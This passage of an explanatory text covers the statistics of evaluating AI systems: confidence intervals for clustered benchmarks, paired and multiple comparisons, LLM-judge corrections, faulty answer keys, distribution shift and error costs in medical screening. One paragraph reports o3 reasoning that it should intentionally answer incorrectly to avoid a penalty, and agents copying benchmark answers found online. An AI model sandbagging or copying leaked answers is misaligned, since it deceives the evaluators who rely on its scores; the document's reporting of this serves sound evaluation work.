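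The referral letters could have the same problem. Suppose 40 doctors wrote ten letters each, and ρ is 0.1 because the system handles some doctors' styles better than others. The design effect is then 1.9, and the 400 letters give about as much information as 210 independent ones. Anglin's method reduces this effective number slightly further to account for the limited number of writers, then uses it in Wilson's formula. The hospital's interval widens to about 87–95%. In Anglin's simulations of a 90% accurate classifier with ρ near 0.1, intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy roughly as often as they should.

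Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how much worse it can get. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark of school arithmetic in which each template produces many versions of one problem. Qiu had a small open mathematics model answer the problems, then drew 1,000 sets of 100 problems under each of four plans, all with the same difficulty mix. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores and the share of ordinary 95% intervals that contained the model's score on the whole pool.

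| Sampling plan | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide under every plan, because its formula does not account for templates. With ten templates, it missed the true value about half the time, and two systems of equal ability could easily have scored 10 points apart. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Writing more versions of each template hardly helps, since going from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

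The simple formula predicts that the spread with ten templates would be 2.8 times the spread with 100, but Qiu measured a ratio of about 3.5. The plan with 100 templates used a large share of the available templates, so its scores varied less than the formula predicts. After allowing for this, Qiu predicted a ratio of 3.49 from a pilot on 15 other source questions, compared with a measured ratio of 3.52.

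Ten templates are too few to estimate the variation between templates well. Qiu tried resampling whole templates from the test set, a common way to allow for grouping, but the resulting intervals still contained the true value only 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the method's intervals never contained the true value when all 40 tasks in a sample came from one project. Taking ρ from a pilot or from earlier systems' results, and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect, brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on both benchmarks.

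This repair worked for a system's average success rate per try, but not for its chance of at least one success in 16 tries, where coverage with ten templates reached only 76%. ρ also varies a lot across benchmarks and systems. On SWE-bench Verified it was typically below 0.04, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. The value of 0.74 comes from one small model on one benchmark, so it may not apply elsewhere.

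### Comparing two systems

When two systems have answered different questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances. If each score has a standard error of 3.6 points, the difference has a standard error of about 5.1 points, so a lead of less than 10 points could easily be luck.

If both systems answered the same questions, the tester can subtract one system's mark from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences. This is a paired comparison. Its variance is

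variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × covariance of the scores

The covariance is positive when the two systems tend to miss the same questions, as they usually do. The earlier interval of −2 to +12 points for system A's lead over system B on 200 questions came from a paired comparison, with a margin of 6.9 points either way. If A had scored 75% and B 70%, treating the two results as separate tests would have widened the margin to 8.7 points. Miller recommends that developers publish these paired results, since readers can't work them out from two separate scores.

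Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. On 500 tasks with scores near 70%, this is about 2 points, so leads below 4 points may be noise.

Wang also found that the luck of individual tries usually contributes more to a paired difference than the choice of questions does. Zhou and Wen's result differs because they measured the uncertainty in one model's score. A hard set of questions lowers both models' scores, so much of its effect disappears when the tester subtracts one score from the other, but the effect of luck remains. Repeating each question is therefore more useful for comparing two models than for scoring one. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems,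 Wang puts the smallest statistically significant difference at 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and between 2 and 4 points with both pairing and averaging over many tries.

### Comparing many systems at once

A leaderboard involves many comparisons, and each is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Each of the six pairs had about a 5% chance of showing a false difference, but at least one pair did so in 19% of the simulated tests.

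The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. In the simulation it reduced the rate of false findings to 4%. Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, where their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 5% threshold, but only three did after the correction. One of those three fell just short under another defensible method, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. Most of the ranking was therefore unsupported, even with nearly 1,500 questions. On their programming problems, Zhou and Wen similarly could not statistically separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard.

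Dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons can be too strict when there are many. A developer choosing among eight models and five prompts has 40 combinations, and so 780 pairs to compare. Results on the same questions tend to rise and fall together, so the comparisons are far from independent. For tests with at least 30 questions, Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf, a resampling method that accounts for this dependence.

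### How many questions a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions n needed to detect a difference of δ between two models:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + within-question variance of A / K + within-question variance of B / K ) / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a false positive rate of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. The term ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of success.

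Suppose a tester wants to detect a difference of 3 points between two models. Each model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5, and the tester has removed the within-question variance. Then ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, and the test needs about 727 questions. Miller's paper gives 969 because it puts ω² at 1/9, which doesn't follow from its formula for paired differences. With one ordinary try per question, each model adds a within-question variance of 1/6, and the requirement rises to about 3,630 questions. Ten tries per question reduce it to about 1,020. Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable after the correction.

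The same formula gives the smallest difference that an existing benchmark can reliably detect. For a benchmark with 198 questions, such as GPQA-Diamond, that difference is about 12.9 points with one try per question and 6.8 points with ten, using the corrected ω². Finding no significant difference on a benchmark of that size is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

### The dispute over small tests

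Miller's intervals depend on the central limit theorem, which needs a large number of questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agree that the approach works with thousands of questions but argue against it below a few hundred. Tests that small are increasingly common because expert-written questions are expensive. The paper's examples include a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a benchmark built from 75 data-science contests.

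A simulation study tested methods of calculating confidence intervals on systems whose true accuracy was known. It drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and, for each one, generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated tests. At 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing questions from the test's own results, also gave intervals that were too narrow. The Wilson interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, even in small tests.

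A simple Bayesian method did too. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After a test with R right answers and W wrong ones, the plausibility of each accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + R and 1 + W, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the credible interval. For 85 of 100 it runs from 76.7% to 90.7%, the same as the Wilson interval to one decimal place. For 20 of 20 it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. The two methods rest on different ideas of probability, but for a single score the choice between them hardly matters. A different starting assumption would change the credible interval, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a uniform one so that the test results determine the interval.

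Coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% means that the interval misses the true value 1.5 times as often as it should. Coverage also varies widely around this average, depending on the true accuracy. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the normal interval has about 95% coverage. At a true accuracy of 98%, coverage is only about 87%, mainly because the system answers every question correctly in 13% of such tests, which produces an interval of zero width.

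Arawjo investigated the dispute independently, using invented accuracies, many of them close to 0 or 100%, and small samples of real benchmark results.

| Interval and number of questions | Coverage, invented accuracies | Coverage, real benchmark results |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 15 questions | 69% | 85% |
| Normal, 100 questions | 91% | 95% |
| Wilson, 15 questions | 96% | 96% |
| Wilson, 100 questions | 95% | 96% |

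Based on these results, Miller's normal interval is adequate for an ordinary benchmark with at least a hundred independent questions and scores well away from 0% and 100%. Bowyer and colleagues are right that it is inadequate for very small tests and for systems that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The Wilson interval is no harder to calculate and does well in all these cases, so there is little reason to use the normal interval for a single score.

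At 100 questions, the choice of formula matters much less than whether the questions are independent. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulation, the normal interval lost 2.5 points of coverage, while with Qiu's ten templates the ordinary interval lost 44 points. A Wilson interval that ignored the templates would also have been far too narrow.

Bowyer and colleagues make a stronger case for Bayesian methods when the questions come in groups. In their simulations of small grouped tests, even intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups did well. They knew of no ready non-Bayesian alternative. Anglin's adjusted Wilson interval, published a year later, is one, though Anglin tested it under a narrower range of conditions.

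They also recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons, but an adjusted normal interval that Bonett and Price published in 2012 performed better in Arawjo's simulations. Its coverage never fell below about 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian method, which Arawjo found to deteriorate beyond about 125 questions. Bayesian methods still have the advantage for measures that aren't simple averages. They can also give a buyer the probability that one system is better than another, which a confidence interval cannot.

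## Errors that a confidence interval does not show

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions and in the system's answers. It assumes that every mark is correct and that the test resembles the work the system will do. When either assumption fails, the result includes systematic error:

error of a score = sampling error + systematic error

Adding questions shrinks only the sampling error, because good and bad luck average out over many questions and a one-sided fault does not.

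Suppose the referral system sorts 88% of letters correctly, but faulty labels raise its average test score to 92%. The usual 95% interval would contain the true 88% about 69% of the time with 100 test letters, 16% of the time with 400, and practically never with 4,000.

### Graders that make mistakes

Testers can't mark essays or medical advice by matching them to a list of answers, so many use a second language model as the grader, or LLM judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its mistakes distort a score. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then

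share accepted = 0.95 × true accuracy + 0.30 × (1 − true accuracy)

With this judge, a system with a true accuracy of 40% scores 56%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 82%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 26. Scores are too high for every system with a true accuracy below about 86% and too low for every system above it. A perfect system would score 95%.

Solving the equation for the true accuracy gives the correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests:

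true accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

For the weaker system, this is (0.56 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.40. In practice, the tester has to estimate the judge's two acceptance rates from answers that people have also graded. These estimates have sampling error too, which Lee and colleagues include in their interval. For each true accuracy, they simulated 10,000 tests, each with 1,000 machine-graded answers and 200 human-graded ones. The ordinary interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

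The correction can fail when a tester compares two models and assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates for both. Suppose models A and B are each right 60% of the time. The judge accepts 95% of right answers from either model, but 30% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, perhaps because B writes more confidently. Their raw scores are 69% and 73%. Correcting both scores with the average acceptance rate for wrong answers, 35%, gives 57% and 63%, so B's false lead grows from 4 points to nearly 7. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to justify any calibration they share between models, and warns that even a modest leftover bias can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied models.

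### A few human grades and many machine grades

Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's score in a different way. The judge grades every answer, and people grade a random sample of them. The tester then adjusts the judge's overall score by the difference between the judge's average and the human average on that sample.

Suppose the judge accepts 560 of 1,000 answers. People grade a random sample of 200 and accept 80, while the judge accepted 112 of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample is 16 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 56% − 16% = 40%. A refined version of this correction gives the judge's grades a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they correlate with the human grades, so that a useless judge has almost no effect on the estimate.

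The table compares four ways of using the same grades, with approximate 95% intervals.

| Method | Estimate (true accuracy 40%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 judge grades, uncorrected | 56% ± 3 points |
| 200 human grades alone | 40% ± 7 points |
| Judge's score corrected for its two acceptance rates | 40% ± 9 to 10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 40% ± 6 points |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, and it is the only interval that misses the true value. Correcting for the acceptance rates gives a wider interval than using human grades alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Their formula implies that a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time before this correction can give a narrower interval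 than human grades alone. One judge met the condition on an easier benchmark.

The correction for acceptance rates has an advantage when the human-graded answers come from a different test. Suppose they come from an older test on which 80% of answers were right. The judge would have accepted 82% of those answers, so simple prediction-powered inference would subtract only the 2-point difference and estimate 54%. The acceptance-rate correction would still give 40%, because it requires only that the judge accept the same share of right answers on both tests, and likewise for wrong answers. A tester who can draw a fresh random sample should generally prefer prediction-powered inference, while one who must reuse old human grades should prefer the acceptance-rate correction.

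In September 2026 Arawjo released evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered inference to nine common statistical tests. Researchers often check that an AI judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then treat its scores as if people had given them. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, this practice was most likely to produce false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The risk of a false finding returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. A likely reason is that when a judge's scores have little random noise, a small, consistent bias is easier to mistake for a real effect.

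One demonstration used 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six judges, whose agreement with the raters was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". But the judges' raw scores showed a highly significant difference (p = 0.00019), mainly because they overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points out of 5. After a correction based on 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of those essays, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time, the rate expected when there is no real difference.

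Using only the 30 human ratings would have been about as safe as the corrected analysis. Adding the judges improved precision, to about what 47 human ratings per topic would have given. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per condition and a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and human scores. At 0.4, each human grade gives about as much precision as one and a half grades would without the judge. If the squared correlation is below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using.

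### Wrong answer keys

A careful human grader will still give the wrong mark if the answer key is wrong. In the airline part of tau-bench, an AI agent handles requests from simulated customers under a written airline policy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When they restricted the test to the other 26, accuracy rose for the 15 models they studied. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results more closely, because a faulty key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

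Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, audited the same 50 tasks and found 25 faulty, 20 of which were also on the earlier list. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin. Removing the 25 tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent solved on all five tries from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents.

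Those two figures imply that the agents solved only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks on all five tries, so half the benchmark added almost nothing but failures. But the audit began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which makes it good at finding answer keys that reject right answers but poor at finding ones that accept wrong answers. The 40.0% could therefore be too high or too low. Automated auditing isn't yet a substitute for human auditors. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, but also flagged 12 that the human auditors considered sound.

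*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger effects. Physicists reviewed problems in their own subfields from six benchmarks. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key wrote the same quantity as √6P/18. On the three benchmarks that draw on existing exercises and exams, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 apparent errors to the grader or the benchmark and four to the model.

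After physicists audited the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions by experts, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on them rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The model got the equivalent of about 96 questions right before the audit and 91 afterwards, so the higher percentage comes from dropping questions. On this benchmark and three others, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, so any wrong answers that the grader had accepted stayed in the score.

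The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, is more convincing. The physicists repaired 29 problems, dropped one, and used the same grader before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs added a missing assumption, and choosing sensible assumptions is part of physics, so the repaired problems may require slightly less skill.

Correcting a benchmark also makes new scores incomparable with old ones. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version of a benchmark of office tasks and 57% on the corrected one. A newer model that scored 57% on the corrected version would only match GPT-4, but a reader who compared that score with GPT-4's original 49% would see a gain of eight percentage points.

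Initial expert review reduces these faults but does not remove them. OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 programming problems to produce the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. It later audited 138 of those 500, which one of its models did not solve consistently, and still found faults. OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it for faults too.

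### Leaked answers and unrepresentative settings

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a system's training data. If a system could solve 60% of the questions without memorisation, but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, it will score 68%, and repeating the test will give the same score.

Contamination is hard to measure because public questions differ from new ones in more ways than whether a model could have seen them in training. After the physicists' corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged about 92% on the three benchmarks built from public exercises and 84% on the three that experts had written from scratch. Memorisation could explain some of that gap, but so could the greater difficulty of the experts' questions. Records of what an agent did can provide more direct evidence of contamination. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that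 found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers, and programming agents that read the fix for a bug in the project's later history.

A test's setup can make a system seem less capable than it is. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which performance rose by 10% after researchers installed missing software packages. In another case, a grader on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, required such exact numbers that it understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Refusals can have the same effect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that it had been underestimating what models could do in cyberattacks because some declined the task or stopped working on it.

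Choosing a prompt by its score biases that score upwards. Suppose a developer tries eight prompts, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and tests each on a different set of 100 questions. The best of the eight scores will average about 67%, but the chosen prompt would score about 60% on fresh questions. Small tests are also a poor way to find the best prompt. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting support tickets and found that choosing the top scorer on 20 tickets missed the best prompt 43% of the time.

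A model may also change its behaviour because it recognises a test. In an evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that scoring too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Testers call this sandbagging. In another run, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and its score alone would not have shown that it considered doing so. These cases show that sandbagging can occur, but not how often, so a tester can't use them to correct a score. A model could also follow safety rules more carefully when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use. A tester can look for either effect by varying the signs that a task is a test, keeping the task itself the same, and comparing the results.

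### When the cases in use differ from the test

A perfectly marked test can still give the wrong figure for a particular hospital if the hospital's data differ from the test data. Statisticians call this difference a distribution shift and distinguish three main kinds.

In a shift in cases, often called covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose the referral system correctly sorts 95% of full letters and 80% of two-line notes. On a test with 80% full letters and 20% notes, its accuracy would be 92%. At a hospital where only 20% of referrals are full letters, its accuracy would be 83%. The hospital knows its own mix, so it can calculate this figure before buying if the provider reports results for each type of referral.

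A shift in base rate changes the share of letters that are urgent, but not what urgent or routine letters look like. A system that catches 60% of urgent letters and leaves 95% of routine ones unflagged is 92% accurate when 8% of letters are urgent, but 84.5% accurate when 30% are.

The relationship between inputs and outcomes can also change, which engineers call concept drift. If a new national guideline makes a symptom urgent, the right answer changes for letters that mention it, even if their text is identical to that of old letters. Reweighting the old results cannot correct for this, because the old labels for those letters are now wrong. Differences between countries can have the same effect. In one Chinese study, the treatment recommendations of IBM's Watson for Oncology matched doctors' decisions for only 12% of stomach cancer patients. Some of that disagreement may reflect different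 treatment practices in China rather than bad advice.

When real customers are more persistent than simulated ones, agents that deal with the public face different cases from those they were tested on. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 sound tau-bench tasks in which the simulated customer pressed for something the airline's policy forbade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The overall scores therefore did not show that an airline with many insistent customers would have had good reason to choose the Gemini model.

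### From sepsis alerts to 1,357 medical devices

External validation means testing a system on cases from somewhere other than where its developer built and tested it, preferably by independent researchers. A well-known example from 2021 concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals had deployed it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, recount that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The model was only slightly better than chance, since it caught 33% of sepsis cases and alerting on a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18%.

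*1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the validation covered nearly 28,000 patients at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, well below Epic's published claims. This measure is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so random guessing would get 0.5. The results apply to the version the hospital was using at the time and are weak evidence about the current one.

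A more recent check of programming agents also found a large gap between test and use. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. Many of the rejected solutions had problems with code quality or ignored the project's standards, which the benchmark did not measure.

Independent checks on medical AI remain uncommon, at least in public records. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They followed links in the FDA's summaries to registered trials, then searched a database of medical papers for results.

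| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered clinical trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Outcomes for patients, such as deaths or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

Twenty-eight of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health as their main result. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three trials. Most devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device may have had little clinical testing.

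The search found evidence for three devices, but the true number could be higher because Abulibdeh and colleagues did not look systematically for unregistered studies, could not open every FDA summary in full, and had no access to makers' unpublished tests. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the study can't show that AI devices are worse tested than others. Still, a hospital looking for public trial evidence about a typical cleared device will probably find none.

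The hospital may not find basic details of the accuracy test either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the FDA's summaries for 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. Only 47% gave a sample size (the median was 300), 18% gave the number of sites, and 4.5% described the patients' demographics. Without those details, a hospital can't calculate a sensible confidence interval or adjust the result to its own mix of patients.

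### What field tests and monitoring can estimate

A deployer can measure some of these errors itself. In the simplest field test, the hospital runs the system on its own letters without showing anyone the flags, while staff sort the letters as usual. If experts label a random sample, the hospital can estimate the system's accuracy for its own case mix and base rate, with an ordinary confidence interval. The estimate still depends on the experts' labels being correct.

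Once the nurse starts to use the flags, she may read only the flagged letters. The records then show what share of those letters are urgent, but not how many urgent letters the system missed. To estimate that number, the hospital needs to check some unflagged letters too. Suppose 4,600 of 5,000 letters in a month have no flag, and a doctor reads a random 200 of those and finds two urgent ones. The best estimate is 46 missed letters that month, with a Wilson interval from about 13 to 164. To narrow the interval, the hospital would have to check more letters or combine several months.

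Acting on a flag can also change the outcome that would have shown whether the flag was right. If staff treat a flagged patient and sepsis never develops, the flag may look like a false alarm in the record. Running the system for a while without showing staff its flags avoids this problem, and so does having experts judge each case from the information available at the time.

Monitoring can detect some shifts before anyone has labelled new cases. A hospital can track the length of its letters, the clinics they come from and the share that the system flags. A sudden rise in flags could mean sicker patients, a new type of letter or a software update, so it is a reason to investigate, not a measure of accuracy. A new guideline may change the right answers without affecting any of these figures, and the hospital can detect that change only by labelling new cases. If labelling is expensive, it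 can have an LLM judge grade every case and an expert grade a random sample, then combine the two sets of grades using prediction-powered inference.

None of this measures whether patients are better off. A hospital system would need to compare similar groups of patients treated with and without the AI, ideally assigned at random. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that makers run trials with at least 2,000 patients at several centres after clearance. A trial of 2,000 patients, split evenly, would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.5%, so it would often miss a smaller but still valuable benefit. The maker may also have replaced the tested version by the time the results arrive.

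## False alarms, misses and the cost of each

Few hospitals can run a trial with 2,000 patients, but any hospital that checks a sample of its letters can count its system's false alarms and misses separately. Accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so a referral system that never flagged anything could score 92%.

### Four outcomes and four measures

A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes. Statisticians call the table of their counts a confusion matrix.

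| | Letter is urgent | Letter is routine |
|---|---|---|
| System flags it | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), a false alarm |
| System leaves it unflagged | False negative (FN), a miss | True negative (TN) |

The most common measures are ratios of these counts:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

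Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of urgent letters that the system flags. Specificity is the share of routine letters that it leaves alone, and the false positive rate is the share of routine letters that it flags. These rates don't depend on how many letters of each kind arrive. When the nurse sees a flag, she wants to know how likely the letter is to be urgent. That probability is the positive predictive value, or precision, and it depends heavily on what share of the incoming letters are urgent.

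### One screener in two clinics

Suppose a screener has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Two clinics each use it on 10,000 letters. The first is a specialist clinic where 20% of letters are urgent, and the second is a clinic where 1% are.

| Per 10,000 letters | Base rate 20% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Urgent letters missed | 200 | 10 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
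| Routine letters left alone | 7,600 | 9,405 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% |

The screener is equally good in both clinics. In each, a flag multiplies the odds that a letter is urgent by 18, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. A flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 4.5:1 in the first clinic, but only from 1:99 to 1:5.5 in the second.

Accuracy is slightly higher in the second clinic, even though most of the alerts there are wrong. Accuracy is a useless standard for that clinic because a system that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate.

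A low predictive value doesn't have to mean a high risk. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 50. The total harm is then 200 × 50 + 400 = 10,400 units at the first clinic and 10 × 50 + 495 = 995 units at the second. The second clinic has less than a tenth of the harm, even though 85% of its alerts are wrong.

Each clinic should also compare the screener with doing without it.

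| Loss per 10,000 letters | Base rate 20% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Use the screener | 10,400 | 995 |
| Flag everything | 8,000 | 9,900 |

If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the first clinic would do better to treat every letter as urgent, even though 82% of the screener's alerts there are right. Flagging the rest of its letters would catch the 200 urgent ones the screener missed and add 7,600 false alarms, or 38 for each urgent letter caught. In practice, thousands of extra early appointments would crowd out other patients, and each false alarm would soon do more harm than this comparison assumes. At the second clinic, flagging every letter would catch the last ten urgent ones but add about 940 false alarms for each, well above 50, so it would not be worthwhile.

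A low predictive value can still do harm indirectly if staff stop trusting the alerts. If the nurse at the second clinic ignored a random half of the alerts, misses would rise from 10 to 55 and the loss from 995 to about 3,000.

### Where to set the alert threshold

Many systems score each letter and flag those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. If the score is a probability, the costs of a miss and a false alarm determine where the threshold should be.

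Let p be the probability that a letter is urgent. A flag is a mistake only if the letter is routine, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm. Leaving the letter unflagged has an expected cost of p × cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

and solving for p gives

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

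If missing an urgent letter is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should flag any letter with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being urgent, or about 2%. A threshold of 50%, a common default in software, is right only if misses and false alarms are equally bad.

The rule also explains why the first clinic should flag every letter. Of the 7,800 letters the screener leaves unflagged there, 200 (2.6%) are urgent, which is still above the threshold. In the second clinic, the figure is 0.1%.

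Base rates affect the probability that goes into the formula, though they don't appear in the formula itself. The probabilities also have to be calibrated, so that about 2% of the letters rated at 2% turn out to be urgent. How much worse a miss is than a false alarm is partly a value judgement, and a provider can't make it for every hospital. A hospital that considers a miss as bad as 10 false alarms, rather than 50, should set its threshold at 9%.

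### Four summary measures

Researchers often want a single number to compare systems. Suppose another screener has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 86%, so it misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms.

| | Original, 20% urgent | Rival, 20% urgent | Original, 1% urgent | Rival, 1% urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per 10,000 letters | 10,400 | 2,120 | 995 | 1,436 |
| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
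| F1 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 letters | 1,792 | 1,958 | 80 | 71 |

The rival screener is a much better choice for the first clinic, and the original for the second. Of the four summary measures, only net benefit leads to the right choice for both.

AUROC, on which the Epic Sepsis Model scored 0.63, measures how well a system ranks urgent letters above routine ones. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. For a screener that gives only a flag or no flag, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is why the two screeners tie. AUROC does not account for the base rate, the cost of each kind of error or the threshold in use. It suits a developer comparing ways to rank letters before anyone has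 chosen a threshold, or a clinic whose staff will read every letter in ranked order.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A miss and a false alarm count equally in this formula, so F1 favours the original screener in the first clinic, even though that screener does five times as much harm there as the rival. The formula leaves out true negatives. F1 is therefore suitable for evaluating searches of a large archive if misses and false alarms matter about equally, because the number of irrelevant documents correctly left out doesn't matter there.

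The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between a system's flags and the truth, and it ranges from −1 to 1. A system that flags cases at random scores about zero at any base rate, so the coefficient is a good check that high accuracy isn't just the result of a rare condition. But it doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does.

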